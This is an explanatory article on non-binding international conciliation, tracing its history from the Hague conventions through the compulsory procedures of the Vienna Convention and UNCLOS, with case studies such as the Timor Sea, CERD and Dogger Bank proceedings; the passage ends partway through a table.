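# Non-binding conciliation in disputes between states or firms

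## What conciliation is and where it came from

Thailand and Cambodia fought twice along their land border in 2025, and nearly 150 people died. Each government accuses the other of starting the fighting, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia launches UN-backed process to settle maritime dispute with Thailand* (2026), so either could present a further attack as retaliation.

Conciliation is one of several procedures that states have devised to try to keep disputes from escalating into a more harmful form of conflict, such as force, sanctions or a lawsuit. An impartial commission examines the dispute, often establishes the facts, and proposes terms that the parties are free to reject. The commission can give both governments an account of the dispute that does not come from their opponent, and terms that neither had to offer first.

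The related procedures differ from conciliation in who acts and what they may do. The table mostly follows the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), which UN lawyers wrote mainly for governments without big legal departments.

| Method | Who acts | Investigates facts? | Proposes terms? | Binds the parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties alone | No neutral investigation | Each side makes its own offers | Only if they reach a binding agreement |
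| Good offices | A third party that both accept, as a channel between them | No | Normally not | No |
| Mediation | A third party that both accept | Usually not formally | Yes | No |
| Inquiry | A commission, sometimes one person | Yes, as its main task | Only if its mandate allows | No, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Conciliation | A commission, sometimes one person | Yes, where facts are in dispute | Yes, as a rule | No |
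| Arbitration | Judges whom the parties choose | Yes | No, it issues an award | Yes |
| Adjudication | A standing court, such as the International Court of Justice | Yes | No, it gives judgment | Yes |

In practice the methods overlap. During the 1962 talks on the transfer of West New Guinea, Secretary-General U Thant asked a "moderator" to meet the parties in secret and help them draft an agenda for formal negotiations. The moderator came to think that he had to get the agreement itself worked out in those meetings. According to the United Nations handbook, a commission of inquiry with a mandate to recommend a solution is sometimes hard to tell from a conciliation commission. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that supplies staff and premises for such proceedings, allows conciliators under its *PCA Optional Conciliation Rules* to recommend no terms if they think that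 wiser. A few treaties, by contrast, make the result of conciliation binding, which puts those procedures outside the definition used here.

### From inquiry to conciliation

The *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1899), adopted at the Hague peace conference, provided for two separate kinds of non-binding help. Under Article 4, a mediator was to reconcile the opposing claims and soothe the resentment between the two states. The mediator's suggestions counted only as advice, and the treaty gave mediators no procedure for establishing the facts. A commission of inquiry heard both sides and investigated the facts that the parties had listed in a special agreement. Its report was limited to a statement of facts, and Article 14 left the two governments "entire freedom as to the effect to be given to this statement". States that wanted a ruling could turn to arbitration,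 where the award ended the dispute without appeal.

The governments also recommended inquiry only for differences "involving neither honour nor vital interests", and a government on the edge of war will seldom admit that its quarrel involves neither. The second Hague convention, of 1907, set out a much fuller procedure for commissions of inquiry but kept the restriction, changing "vital" to "essential".

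By then, states had gone further in practice than the text did. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *International Conciliation and Mediation at the PCA* traces conciliation to the Dogger Bank inquiry of 1905 between Britain and Russia, whose commissioners considered law and diplomacy as well as facts. Kohen (2020), in *The Paradox of Conciliation*, adds another forerunner, the joint commission that the United States and Britain created for the US-Canadian boundary waters. That commission could both inquire and make recommendations. From 1913 the United States also signed the Bryan treaties, which provided for permanent commissions of inquiry.

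Conciliation proper appeared when treaty drafters gave the same commission both powers, to investigate and to propose. Chile and Sweden signed the earliest such treaty that Kohen lists, in March 1920. Switzerland adopted a policy of seeking conciliation agreements in 1919 and concluded its first with Germany in 1921; Norway and Sweden followed in 1924. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Background Paper*, Switzerland reasoned that a commission that made proposals based on its findings would spare governments the political damage of losing before an arbitrator or a court. Germany signed further such treaties at Locarno in 1925 with Belgium, France, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Treaties of this type created permanent commissions and often made conciliation compulsory for all non-legal disputes.

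International bodies encouraged the trend. In 1922 the Assembly of the League of Nations passed a resolution urging states to send their disputes to conciliation commissions. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, urged states in its *Règlement sur la procédure de conciliation* (1927) to keep making conciliation treaties, and offered principles for drafting them. The General Act of 1928, concluded in Geneva, was the first multilateral treaty to include conciliation, alongside arbitration and referral to the League's court.

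The United Nations reissued that treaty after the war as the *Revised General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1949). Under its first article, states that joined agreed to send to conciliation "disputes of every kind" that diplomacy had failed to settle. They could still make reservations, but the Hague's general exception for honour and vital interests was gone. Governments could accept the wider scope partly because they were still free to refuse whatever the commission proposed.

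Article 15 of the revised act combines the two older methods, inquiry and mediation. The commission clarifies the questions in dispute and collects information, "by means of enquiry or otherwise", as a commission of inquiry would. It then tries to bring the parties to an agreement, as a mediator would, and may tell them what terms it thinks suitable and how long they have to decide. The advantage over using the methods separately is that the people who heard the witnesses also draft the terms. A mediator who hasn't investigated has to work around a factual dispute or take somebody's word, and a commission of inquiry limited to fact-finding leaves the parties to work out what should follow from its report.

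By 1945 conciliation was an established method of settling international disputes. Article 33 of the United Nations Charter requires the parties to any dispute likely to endanger international peace to seek a solution first by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional arrangements or other peaceful means "of their own choice". The parties need not try these methods in the order listed, and the article does not favour conciliation over the others.

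Lawyers still quote the later definition in the Institut de Droit International's *International Conciliation* (1961), which replaced the rules of 1927. It defines conciliation as a method for settling international disputes "of any nature". The parties set up a commission, either permanently or for one dispute, which "proceeds to the impartial examination of the dispute" and tries to define terms they could accept, or simply gives them whatever help towards a settlement they have asked for. Under a without-prejudice rule, if the procedure fails, no admission or proposal made during it affects either side's rights or arguments.

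In its 1961 rules, the Institut de Droit International adopted the Hague inquiry rules on witnesses, experts and visits to the scene, but left out the article that requires a commission to report the facts it has found. The commission's president may explain why the terms deserve acceptance, but is to avoid definitive conclusions on disputed facts unless the parties have asked for them. A conciliation under these rules can therefore succeed without anyone stating what happened. This matters a good deal for incidents. It may make a settlement easier to accept, but if the dispute is mainly about what happened, it may also leave the most important question unanswered.

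The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties brought a further change, compulsory conciliation. Western governments wanted binding settlement of disputes under the convention and others refused, so the negotiators adopted compulsory conciliation as a last-minute compromise. It is compulsory in that one party can start the procedure without the other's new consent, but the result is still only a recommendation. The drafters of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) refined the procedure in 1982, and Timor-Leste later used the UNCLOS procedure against Australia in the Timor Sea case.

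### Many treaties, few known cases

By 1940 states had concluded nearly 200 conciliation treaties, but the NUS Centre for International Law counts only around 20 known conciliations between states since the start of the twentieth century. States have also rarely used the institutions set up for conciliation. The UN General Assembly provided for a panel for inquiry and conciliation in 1949, and fifteen governments named people to serve on it, but no one had used it by 1992. The General Assembly also created a conciliation commission for the Congo in 1961, which the Congolese government never called on. The Permanent Court of Arbitration formally added conciliation to its remit in 1937 and lists three cases from the next two decades, followed by the Timor Sea proceedings of 2016 to 2018. The conciliation over the maritime claims of Thailand and Cambodia, whose commission began work in September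 2026, was only the second compulsory conciliation under UNCLOS since the convention entered into force in 1994, as Sato (2026) notes in *Bridging the Gulf?*.

The suggestion in Leiden Law Blog's *The infrequent use of conciliation* is that the procedure falls between two stools. In a minor dispute direct talks are quicker and cheaper than appointing a commission. In a major one governments want the authority of a binding decision. The first half of this seems right. The second is doubtful as a general rule, because some governments want nothing less than a binding decision on a major matter. Thailand has repeatedly refused to take its disputes with Cambodia to the International Court of Justice. It did accept the conciliation, and The Nation's *Thailand accepts UNCLOS conciliation with Cambodia but says outcome is not binding* records how firmly Thai officials stressed the last point. (Under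 the convention a refusal would not have stopped the proceedings, so this was not a free choice either.)

Ian Sinclair, a British international lawyer, drew a different conclusion from the small number of cases. He thought that conciliation clauses restrain governments simply by existing, and that "the less they are utilised the more effective they will be". He may have been right about some treaties, but rare use cannot be evidence for his view, because a clause may go unused either because it deters misconduct or because everyone has forgotten it.

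Kohen concludes from two studies in the volume his chapter introduces that it is a mistake to believe states never made much use of conciliation. Steiger examines conciliations involving European states between 1931 and 1957, and Mbengue and Koagne Zouapet examine African experience that lawyers elsewhere have largely ignored. The United Nations handbook gives some support for Kohen's conclusion in Europe, listing commissions between Belgium and Denmark in 1952, France and Switzerland in 1955, and Italy and Switzerland in 1956.

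This mainly corrects the history. Kohen himself describes conciliation today as "largely unemployed", and says the same of the power to start it unilaterally. The count of cases is also uncertain. Proceedings are usually confidential, so some may have left no public trace, and writers sometimes classify the same case differently. The Singapore centre's comparison of methods calls the division of the East African Community's assets a mediation, while the Leiden post calls it a successful conciliation.

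The number of treaties is also a poor measure of demand for conciliation. In 2015 the NUS Centre for International Law examined 140 multilateral treaties with a compulsory third-party procedure. Of these, 22 provided for conciliation, 16 of them environmental, while 43 per cent provided for arbitration. Kohen observes that conciliation usually enters a treaty as the fallback between states that favour courts and states that reject them, and later drafters copied the 1969 clause from one convention to the next. Such a clause shows that governments could tolerate conciliation but is weak evidence that they meant to use it, so the small number of cases relative to treaties is less of a failure than it looks.

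### Cooling an incident and settling a dispute

A count of conciliation cases also combines cases with two different aims. One is to calm an incident by lowering tension, preventing further reprisals and gaining time. The other is to settle the underlying dispute by reaching agreed terms on, for example, a boundary, a debt or fishing rights.

Conciliation grew out of fact-finding and mediation, and the United Nations handbook distinguishes between containing a dispute and resolving it for both methods. Impartial fact-finding can help resolve a dispute, but it can also reduce tension and keep a dispute from arising or worsening. The mere presence of a fact-finding body can stabilize a dangerous situation, and such bodies have sometimes served as a line of communication between the opposing sides. Mediation may aim at a provisional arrangement, such as a ceasefire, or at a permanent solution.

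Easing tensions and settling a dispute require different things. Tensions have to be eased quickly, and sometimes a credible statement that an attack was a mistake, or that nobody yet knows whether it was, is enough. A settlement can take years of work on interests that have little to do with the incident, and both governments must accept terms they will have to defend at home. A commission can therefore ease tensions but fail to produce a settlement. The reverse can also happen, if the parties sign a boundary treaty but go on blaming each other for the dead.

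The conciliation between Thailand and Cambodia is separate from their ceasefire. The ceasefire dates from late December 2025, months before Cambodia started the conciliation on 2 June 2026. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to International Law in UNCLOS Conciliation with Thailand* (2026) reports from Singapore on the commission's first meeting. The commission is dealing with about 26,000 square kilometres of sea that both countries claim, and the gas and oil beneath it. Thailand wants it to consider only the maritime boundary, while Cambodia's notification appeared to cover joint development and resource sharing as well. Neither version of the mandate includes who started the fighting on land.

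## Starting the procedure: consent, mandate, commissioners and rules

Cambodia had a treaty right to start its conciliation with Thailand, but a government without such a right has to persuade its opponent to take part. In either case, someone must then decide what the commission may examine, who sits on it, and what may be done with the information the parties give it.

### Ways of bringing a party in

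The simplest way to start conciliation is for the parties to agree to it once they are in dispute. Iceland and Norway did this in May 1980 over the continental shelf between Iceland and the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen. Their commission reported in June 1981, and the two governments signed a treaty that October. Because both had agreed to the commission, they did not have to argue about whether it should exist. The drawback is that the parties have to agree on a procedure when they may agree on little else.

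A treaty can set out a conciliation procedure in advance, so that states don't have to write the rules during a dispute. It may still leave each state free to decline. Under Article 284 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, one party to a dispute can invite the other to conciliation, but if the other refuses, the conciliation does not go ahead.

The third way is the unilateral trigger of compulsory conciliation, to which a state consents when it joins the treaty.

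### The two model clauses

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the trigger for disputes over whether a treaty is invalid, has ended or can be suspended. If one state makes such a claim and another objects, they have twelve months to find a solution. After that, under Article 66, either can send a request to the UN Secretary-General and start the procedure in the convention's Annex. Each side names two conciliators and those four choose a chairman. The Secretary-General fills any seat left empty, so a government cannot block the commission by naming nobody. The commission has twelve months to report. (Disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, can go to the International Court of Justice instead.)

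Members of the law of the sea convention, by contrast, accept binding settlement in general, but Article 298 lets a state opt out for certain subjects, including sea boundaries. A state that opts out on boundaries must accept conciliation on them if its opponent asks for it. The Timor Sea Conciliation Commission's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission Between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018) describes how negotiators reached this arrangement. In 1974 nine states, including Australia, proposed letting governments exempt boundary disputes. Early drafts required any state that did so to name another procedure with a binding result. Some governments rejected any binding decision on their boundaries, while others rejected any exemption. In 1979 the chairman of the group working on the problem concluded that compulsory conciliation was the only realistic compromise,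 and it was added to the draft the following year.

Under Article 298, the dispute must have arisen after the convention came into force, and the parties must have negotiated for a reasonable time without success. The commission cannot take a dispute that necessarily involves an unsettled question of sovereignty over land. This last condition matters in practice because many maritime disputes begin with an island that two states claim.

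Australia opted out of binding settlement of its sea boundaries in March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent. According to *The Timor Sea Conciliation* (Tamada, 2020), this left conciliation as the only procedure Timor-Leste could start over the boundary. Timor-Leste started conciliation in April 2016.

### Objections and empty chairs

A reluctant state can still argue that its dispute falls outside the clause. Under Annex V of the convention, which contains the conciliation procedure, the commission itself decides such objections, although it can only make recommendations on the substance of the dispute.

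Australia used this opening two days after the commission came into being, asking for a separate ruling on competence before anything else. Timor-Leste opposed both the objection and the request for a separate ruling. The commissioners held a three-day hearing in August 2016, under more formal rules than they used later, and rejected Australia's objections on 19 September. They came to think that no agreement would have been possible if they had left the question open. They were judging their own decision, but their view is plausible, because a government that still hopes to have the proceedings thrown out has little reason to reveal what it would settle for.

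Under Annex V, the proceedings can go ahead even if a party does not take part. If the parties reach no agreement, the commission must report its conclusions on the relevant questions of fact and law, along with any recommendations. The Timor Sea Conciliation Commission reasoned that this duty must also apply when a party is absent. A government that stays away may therefore still face a report that it did nothing to influence, and that report goes to the UN Secretary-General.

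It is hard to judge from the law of the sea how effective that threat is, because Australia stayed in the conciliation after losing its challenge to the commission's competence. A case of outright refusal arose under a different treaty.

### The racial discrimination complaints

The 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination contains the only compulsory procedure for complaints between states in the UN human rights system, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an ‘Amicable Solution’ in the Universal Human Rights System* (2021) explains. The convention's drafters borrowed heavily from an early text of the covenant on civil and political rights. Governments later made the covenant's procedure optional but did not make the same change to the convention's.

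A state complains to the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), a body of experts, which decides whether it has jurisdiction and whether the complaint is admissible. The committee's chair must then appoint a conciliation commission of five. Unlike under the law of the sea, the committee therefore decides the main objections before any conciliator is appointed. No state used the procedure for over fifty years, until states filed three complaints within two months in 2018.

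Qatar brought two of these cases on the same day, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, over what it called their blockade. The committee accepted both in August 2019, and each case went to its own commission. In January 2021 Qatar and its neighbours settled their dispute at Al-Ula, and Qatar asked the commissions to stop. They suspended both cases and gave the states a year from the Al-Ula declaration to say whether they wanted to resume. Neither commission had proposed a settlement, and the Al-Ula agreement came from diplomacy outside the commissions.

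Qatar had also sued the Emirates at the International Court of Justice. In February 2021 the court ruled that the convention's term "national origin" does not cover discrimination by nationality, although the committee had earlier ruled that it does. A government that loses a challenge to an expert committee's competence can cite this disagreement to argue that the committee got the law wrong.

The third complaint, by the State of Palestine against Israel, concerned the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Israel objected from the first week. It had notified the UN in 2014 that it did not regard Palestine as a state or as a party to the convention, and it argued that the two therefore had no treaty relations under which Palestine could complain. The committee rejected this argument in December 2019, holding that states owe the convention's obligations to all its members together, so a bilateral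 dispute over recognition does not remove them. Israel argued its case before the committee on the day of the decision but refused to take part in anything that followed.

CERD's *Report of the ad hoc conciliation commission on the inter-State communication* (2024) describes how the refusal affected the procedure. The convention allows the parties to agree on the commission's five members. When they could not, the committee elected all five from its own ranks. The commission asked to visit Israel and got no answer. It considered using third parties as go-betweens, and its members met some possible ones informally, without result. It called both sides to a conciliation meeting in September 2023 but cancelled it when Israel repeated its objections. Israel's diplomats still kept asking the secretariat for news of the commission's work.

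The commissioners could not visit the territory either, so they worked from written sources, including Israel's earlier submissions. They decided they could not apply the standard of proof usual in UN reports, but still concluded that settlement policy, building restrictions and limits on movement amounted to racial segregation. They made recommendations to both sides and to other states.

Israel's written response, *CERD Ad hoc “Conciliation Commission” Report* (2024), rejects the result entirely. The government cites a 2019 memorandum in which, it says, the UN's legal office advised that the committee could not examine the complaint. It calls the committee biased, quoting a member who had labelled Israel a "true terrorist State", and asks how anyone can take seriously findings that their authors could not verify. But in December 2025 the committee called on states to act on the conclusions,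 according to Scoop's *State Of Palestine V Israel*.

Israel told the committee in 2021 that a conciliation commission has no basis unless both states are willing. The commissioners answered that both states had accepted a duty to cooperate when they joined the convention, and that one state's refusal did not release the commission from its own duties. The commissioners have the stronger argument on the text, if one accepts that the convention applied between the two states. Israel's position is closer to the truth about the practical effect. With one party absent, the commission could not reconcile the two, and its report resembles that of an inquiry with limited access. The report may be useful to other governments, but it did not bring the parties closer to terms.

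Israel was partly responsible for the problems of proof it complained about, since its refusal prevented the commission from visiting. This is a weakness of any compulsory procedure, because a party can damage the findings by staying away and then cite that damage as a reason to ignore them.

### A court without a case

No state has yet started conciliation at the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva, which belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The court's founding convention was signed in Stockholm in 1992 and came into force in December 1994. It allows one state party to start conciliation against another. According to the OSCE, the two states then have thirty days after the commission's report to accept the recommendations, and can go on to arbitration if they have agreed to it.

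As of July 2026, nobody had brought a dispute to the OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration. The court's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still describes "dealing with a first case" as the goal of its outreach. Students in Ljubljana have argued hypothetical disputes under the court's convention five times. The court's only employee works part-time, and the members of its governing Bureau are unpaid. It spent about 110,600 Swiss francs in 2025, somewhat more than the states contributed.

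Kohen is encouraged by the number of states that have joined, which was 34 when he wrote in 2020 and is still 34. He also notes that the conflicts best suited to the court are in Central and Eastern Europe, and that some parties to them have never joined the convention. Emmanuel Decaux, who presided over the court until November 2025, has a better argument for patience. He twice served as rapporteur under another OSCE procedure, the Moscow Mechanism for human rights, and saw that governments can return to a forgotten procedure in a crisis. He also thought the court could advertise itself only so far without losing its independence.

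A government with a grievance often seems to prefer a court if it can reach one, and this is a likelier obstacle to conciliation than cost or the lack of a way to start it. Kohen gives the example of Bolivia, which wanted sovereign access to the Pacific through Chile. A regional treaty, the Pact of Bogotá, offered Bolivia both compulsory conciliation and the International Court of Justice. Bolivia chose the court and lost in 2018, when the judges found that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate access. Kohen thinks conciliation might have been wiser, since Bolivia wanted something it had no legal right to. This seems right in hindsight, though a commission could not have made Chile give up territory either.

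### Ripeness

Many scholars of mediation would look first at the timing of these cases. The political scientist I. William Zartman argued that parties engage seriously only when a conflict is "ripe", meaning that each side feels stuck in a stalemate that hurts it and believes the other might accept some way out. On this view, a commission that starts too early will fail however well its members work.

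The Timor Sea dispute fits fairly well, since both governments were losing something by waiting. Petroleum revenue supplied 82 per cent of Timor-Leste's government budget in 2016, and the main producing field was expected to last only until 2022. The much larger Greater Sunrise gas fields lay undeveloped while the boundary was unsettled. Australia told the commission that the dispute had harmed relations with a neighbour whose stability it valued.

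Yet Australia did not seem ready to settle. It opposed the commission's competence, and the Timor Sea Conciliation Commission writes that Australia "has come to see" the proceedings as an opportunity, which suggests that its attitude changed. If so, the compulsory start helped create the willingness that the theory treats as a condition for starting. Perhaps the best argument for letting one side start conciliation alone is that a government may find it easier to explore a settlement in a procedure it could not prevent than to ask for such a procedure itself.

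The Palestinian complaint fits the theory less well. The commissioners wrote that they had kept expecting Israel's position to change until the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, after which bringing the parties together became "unrealistic". But Israel had refused to take part long before, for reasons that a better moment would not have removed. The commission was also created more than three and a half years after the complaint, so any favourable moment in 2018 would have passed before it existed.

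Ripeness is hard to test in general, because observers tend to recognise the right moment only after talks have succeeded. The idea is more useful before talks start, as a reason to ask what each government will lose in the next year if nothing changes.

### Narrow or broad terms of reference

Once one or both parties are taking part, the commission needs to know which issues it may deal with. Governments that come reluctantly usually want narrow terms of reference, which limit what they can lose and make taking part easier to defend at home. An example is Thailand's wish to limit Cambodia's case to the maritime boundary. A narrow mandate also protects the commission from the charge of overreach. Israel objected that the CERD commission, set up to deal with racial discrimination, had discussed the conduct of hostilities in Gaza.

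The argument for broad terms is that they give the commission more issues to trade against each other. If the only question is where a line should run, one side can gain only at the other's expense. In the Timor Sea conciliation, the request concerned permanent maritime boundaries, but Annex V also lets a commission draw attention to "any measures which might facilitate an amicable settlement". The commissioners interpreted those words very broadly. They began with confidence-building measures and moved on to the boundary, then to revenue sharing and the management of the gas fields. The parties later asked them to stay on and help decide how to develop the gas.

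That sequence suggests that a government can accept a narrow mandate at the start and agree to widen it as it comes to trust the commission. The party that needs the broader bargain bears the risk, because its opponent may never agree to widen the mandate.

A mandate can also put one party in the position of a defendant, as happened to Israel when the CERD commission examined another state's allegations of violations. Tamada observes that the law of the sea text avoids this by referring to "the party instituting the proceedings" and "the other party", rather than to an applicant and a respondent as a court would. The wording matters because a government can more easily attend a procedure about a shared boundary than one about its own wrongdoing.

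The parties should also settle early whether they want an agreement or a set of recommendations. In the oldest conciliation procedures, the commission heard both sides and then issued a report meant to bring them together. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's 1996 rules, by contrast, focus only on reaching agreement and do not provide for a report. Annex V allows both approaches. Timor-Leste and Australia told their commissioners in July 2016 that they wanted to try for an agreement before any report. The commissioners accepted this but thought it very important to keep the option of a substantive report, because the parties' willingness to make hard compromises might rise and fall.

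Rules also differ on how far conciliators should go into the law. Under the 1996 United Nations Model Rules for the Conciliation of Disputes between States, a commission does not rule formally on legal issues unless both parties ask it to. The Jan Mayen commissioners studied other boundary cases but thought it inappropriate to discuss them in their report. The Timor Sea Conciliation Commission took a middle course. It would discuss the parties' legal positions where this helped towards a settlement, but would not encourage any deal it thought contrary to international law.

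### Choosing the commissioners

Most of these procedures use five members, but they differ in how many a party can choose. Timor-Leste and Australia each named two, and those four chose the chairman after consulting the governments. In the OSCE court, according to the OSCE, each party names one member and the Bureau names the other three. Christian Tomuschat, a former president of that court, has said that the parties enjoy "almost complete freedom" in choosing the members, which is hard to reconcile with the Bureau naming the majority.

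A government can more easily trust a commission that includes members it appointed, and those members can explain to their colleagues what a proposal would mean in that government's politics. But they may also act as its advocates. A neutral majority reduces this risk and lets an institution set up a commission quickly even when one party is slow. However, a government that has chosen only one member in five may feel less bound to listen. The CERD commission is the extreme case, because the respondent chose none of its members. In the two Qatar cases, by comparison, six of the ten commissioners came from outside the committee, and one was a former vice-president of the International Court of Justice.

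Kohen argues that successful conciliation depends essentially on the conciliators' impartiality, so no one with a prior view of the dispute should serve. The committee elected all five conciliators from its own members after it had already ruled against one party's objections. That was hard to reconcile with Kohen's standard, at least in appearance, but the convention left the committee little choice once the parties had failed to agree. The Timor Sea rules dealt with the problem by letting a party challenge a conciliator.

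The voting rule affects how much party appointments matter. Annex V lets a majority adopt the report, while the Jan Mayen commission could make only unanimous recommendations. Unanimity gives every member a veto, but it also makes the result harder for a government to dismiss, because its own appointee has signed it.

The Timor Sea commissioners concluded that conciliation takes a "careful mix of diplomatic and legal skills", in different combinations at different stages. Their chairman, Peter Taksøe-Jensen, was a Danish ambassador who had also been a senior UN legal official. The other four included a former judge of the International Court of Justice and a judge of the law of the sea tribunal. Lawyers suited the early dispute over competence, and a diplomat could speak privately to political leaders. By Tamada's account of their careers, none of the five was a petroleum specialist, though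 the last open question was how to develop a gas field. A dispute that is technical from the beginning probably needs an expert among the members, or at least one who advises them throughout. The argument for using experts as advisers rather than members is that a commission can change its adviser when the question changes.

### Separate meetings and control over disclosure

The Timor Sea commission also had to decide whether to meet the two governments together. Kohen considers an adversarial procedure a basic characteristic of conciliation and an advantage, because each side can answer what the other has put forward. The commissioners used this procedure for the hearing on competence, but afterwards held most of their meetings with one party at a time. They believed that their most important discussions would never have taken place in joint meetings. The chairman or a small delegation could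 also talk to either government and report back to the other commissioners. Staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as the registry, carried informal messages.

Separate meetings require more trust in the conciliators, because neither government can check what they tell the other or whether a concession they report was really on offer. Each government also needs to be sure that the conciliators will keep its remarks confidential. The commission's rules therefore barred the commissioners from passing on a document or statement, to the other party or to the public, without the consent of the party that had supplied it. Timor-Leste had particular reason to care about confidentiality, because in 2013 it had taken Australia to the International Court of Justice over documents seized from the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers.

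Because a sea boundary affects fishermen, companies and taxpayers who take no part in the talks, the Timor Sea Conciliation Commission webcast an opening session in August 2016 and issued regular press releases. It kept the bargaining private because the commissioners expected that in public sessions each side would speak to its audience at home.

Whether to publish the final report was left open at first. Both governments eventually expected publication, and they could comment on a draft and ask for deletions. The rules also allowed confidential supplementary reports to each side, so a commission could publish what both governments would accept and tell each one privately where it thought that government's case was weak. This limits the published report's value as evidence, because it conveys the substance of what the parties told the commissioners only as far as the parties agreed, and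 it could omit an embarrassing episode.

### The without-prejudice rule

Confidentiality protects a government from the public and from its opponent during the talks, but the government also needs protection afterwards if the talks fail and the dispute goes to court. When the conciliation began, Timor-Leste had two arbitrations pending against Australia, one of them about the validity of an earlier treaty on the same waters. Without some protection, each government would have had to treat every remark to the commission as possible evidence.

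Article 26 of the commission's rules, which built on the Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules, barred the parties from using anything said or submitted in the conciliation in later judicial or arbitral proceedings on the same dispute. Article 25 barred the conciliators from acting in such proceedings as arbitrator, counsel, representative or witness. The commissioners also took a provision from the UN Model Rules that allows a party to accept recommended terms without accepting the legal or factual reasoning behind them.

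The bar on later roles exists because a conciliator may learn the lowest offer a government would accept, and no government wants its case decided by someone who knows that figure. Egypt and Israel took the opposite approach in 1986 in their dispute over the boundary at Taba. They appointed a five-member arbitral tribunal and let three of its members, including the two national ones, attempt conciliation partway through. The attempt failed, and all five then decided the case. Kohen criticises the arrangement because some of the arbitrators knew what the parties had discussed in conciliation and others did not. He doubts that anyone should do both jobs in one case. A combined body can work faster because its members already know the file, but for most disputes his objection seems stronger.

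Governments may be allowed to accept a commission's terms without accepting the premises behind them. A government can then pay for damage without admitting that it caused the damage, for instance, or accept a boundary without giving up the legal theory behind its other boundaries. The commission may then be able to propose terms that neither government could have accepted as a statement of law.

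These protections can keep an offer out of a courtroom, but the opponent will still know about it and may bargain harder the next time. They also do not stop a commission that has failed to get an agreement from reporting its own conclusions on the facts and the law, which Annex V requires it to do. A government with a weak legal case and a strong interest in secrecy might reasonably prefer rules without such a report.

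### The deadline

Annex V gives a commission twelve months to report. For the Timor Sea commission, that period would have ended on 25 June 2017 if counted from the day the commission was formed. In their ruling on competence, the commissioners decided that the period should start only once they had dealt with the objections, which moved the deadline to 19 September. They reasoned that otherwise a state could use up the time by objecting, or a commission might rush its consideration of a justified objection to save time for the talks.

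The parties to the Timor Sea conciliation reached their main agreement on 30 August 2017 and extended the proceedings several months beyond the twelve-month limit to turn it into a treaty. The Timor Sea Conciliation Commission concluded from this that twelve months is not a realistic estimate of how long a successful conciliation takes. It sees the limit as a safeguard against an unproductive conciliation dragging on. The parties can agree to extend talks that are going well, and either party can let them lapse if they are not.

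This reading is sensible, and a reluctant government has more reason to take part if it knows it can leave after a year. But the dates also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the deadline pushed the parties to settle. They settled twenty days before time ran out, and the commissioners acknowledge that a deadline helps parties concentrate on what they could accept. Promising an extension at the outset would probably have weakened that effect.

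## Establishing the disputed facts

Once a commission has its members, mandate and rules, it can turn to any facts the parties dispute. The parties to a boundary dispute may agree on the facts, but after a shooting or a sinking governments nearly always disagree, and each has usually carried out an investigation that clears its own forces.

The commission first asks both governments to preserve logs, wreckage and recordings, because these soon disappear. Each government then files its account of events. Its agent, the lawyer or officer who represents it, calls witnesses, and the other side may question them. Experts, preferably chosen by the commission, examine the technical points. The commissioners note where the two accounts agree and concentrate on the rest. On each disputed point, they decide what happened and how sure they are. Finally, if their mandate allows it, they say who was responsible.

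WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports, dating from 1905 to 1962, by commissions of the kind the Hague conventions provided for. All five concern incidents at sea, where witnesses are few and the scene cannot be preserved.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 Russia sent its Baltic fleet to the Far East to fight Japan. Russian agents had warned the commander, Vice-Admiral Rozhestvensky, that torpedo boats might attack him on the way, and fresh reports of suspicious vessels made him leave his anchorage off Denmark a day early. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905), sent to Washington by the American ambassador in London, includes the commissioners' report, which gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed.

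At about eight in the evening on 21 October, the Russian transport Kamchatka, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, met a Swedish ship and some other vessels and fired on them. Its captain radioed that torpedo boats were attacking him "on all sides". Rozhestvensky estimated that the attackers could reach him at about one in the morning, and told his ships to be doubly alert.

At about that hour his battleships came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. The fishermen sent up a green rocket, a routine signal telling the boats which way to trawl. The rocket alerted the officers on the Russian flagship, and their lookouts then thought they saw a torpedo boat approaching at speed. The admiral gave the order to fire. In ten to twelve minutes, the shelling killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five others. Several shells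 also hit the Russian cruiser Aurora.

Some British newspapers called for war. On 25 November Britain and Russia signed an agreement setting up a commission of five admirals, from the British, Russian, French, American and Austro-Hungarian navies. The agreement's second article, as printed in The Spectator (1904), required the admirals to report particularly on where responsibility lay and on "the degree of blame". This went well beyond the 1899 Hague convention, which provided only for a statement of facts. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) describes the commission's authority as extending to punishment, but the text in The Spectator mentions only responsibility and blame.

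The commission held its hearings in Paris from January 1905. Both governments began by filing statements of fact, and according to *North Sea Commission*, a press telegram of 20 January, neither had changed its story. Russia maintained that its ships had fired on two torpedo boats, and that they had to keep firing after noticing the fishermen in order to protect the battleships. Representatives of each side then cross-examined the other's witnesses and experts, much as in a criminal trial (*Churkin's promise*, The Conversation). Russia sent four officers to testify, but none from the Aurora, and did not produce that ship's logs. By the closing arguments in February, the disagreement had narrowed. The Spectator (1905) summarised Britain's case as a claim that the Russian officers had been deceived and had lost control of their fire, so Britain was no longer asking the admirals to find that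 anyone had shot at fishermen on purpose.

The commissioners reported on 26 February, three months after the agreement. They gave the prevailing opinion on each main point and noted where they were unanimous.

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Were the admiral's standing orders on opening fire excessive? | No, given the warnings he had received | Majority |
| Did the trawlers do anything hostile? | No | Unanimous |
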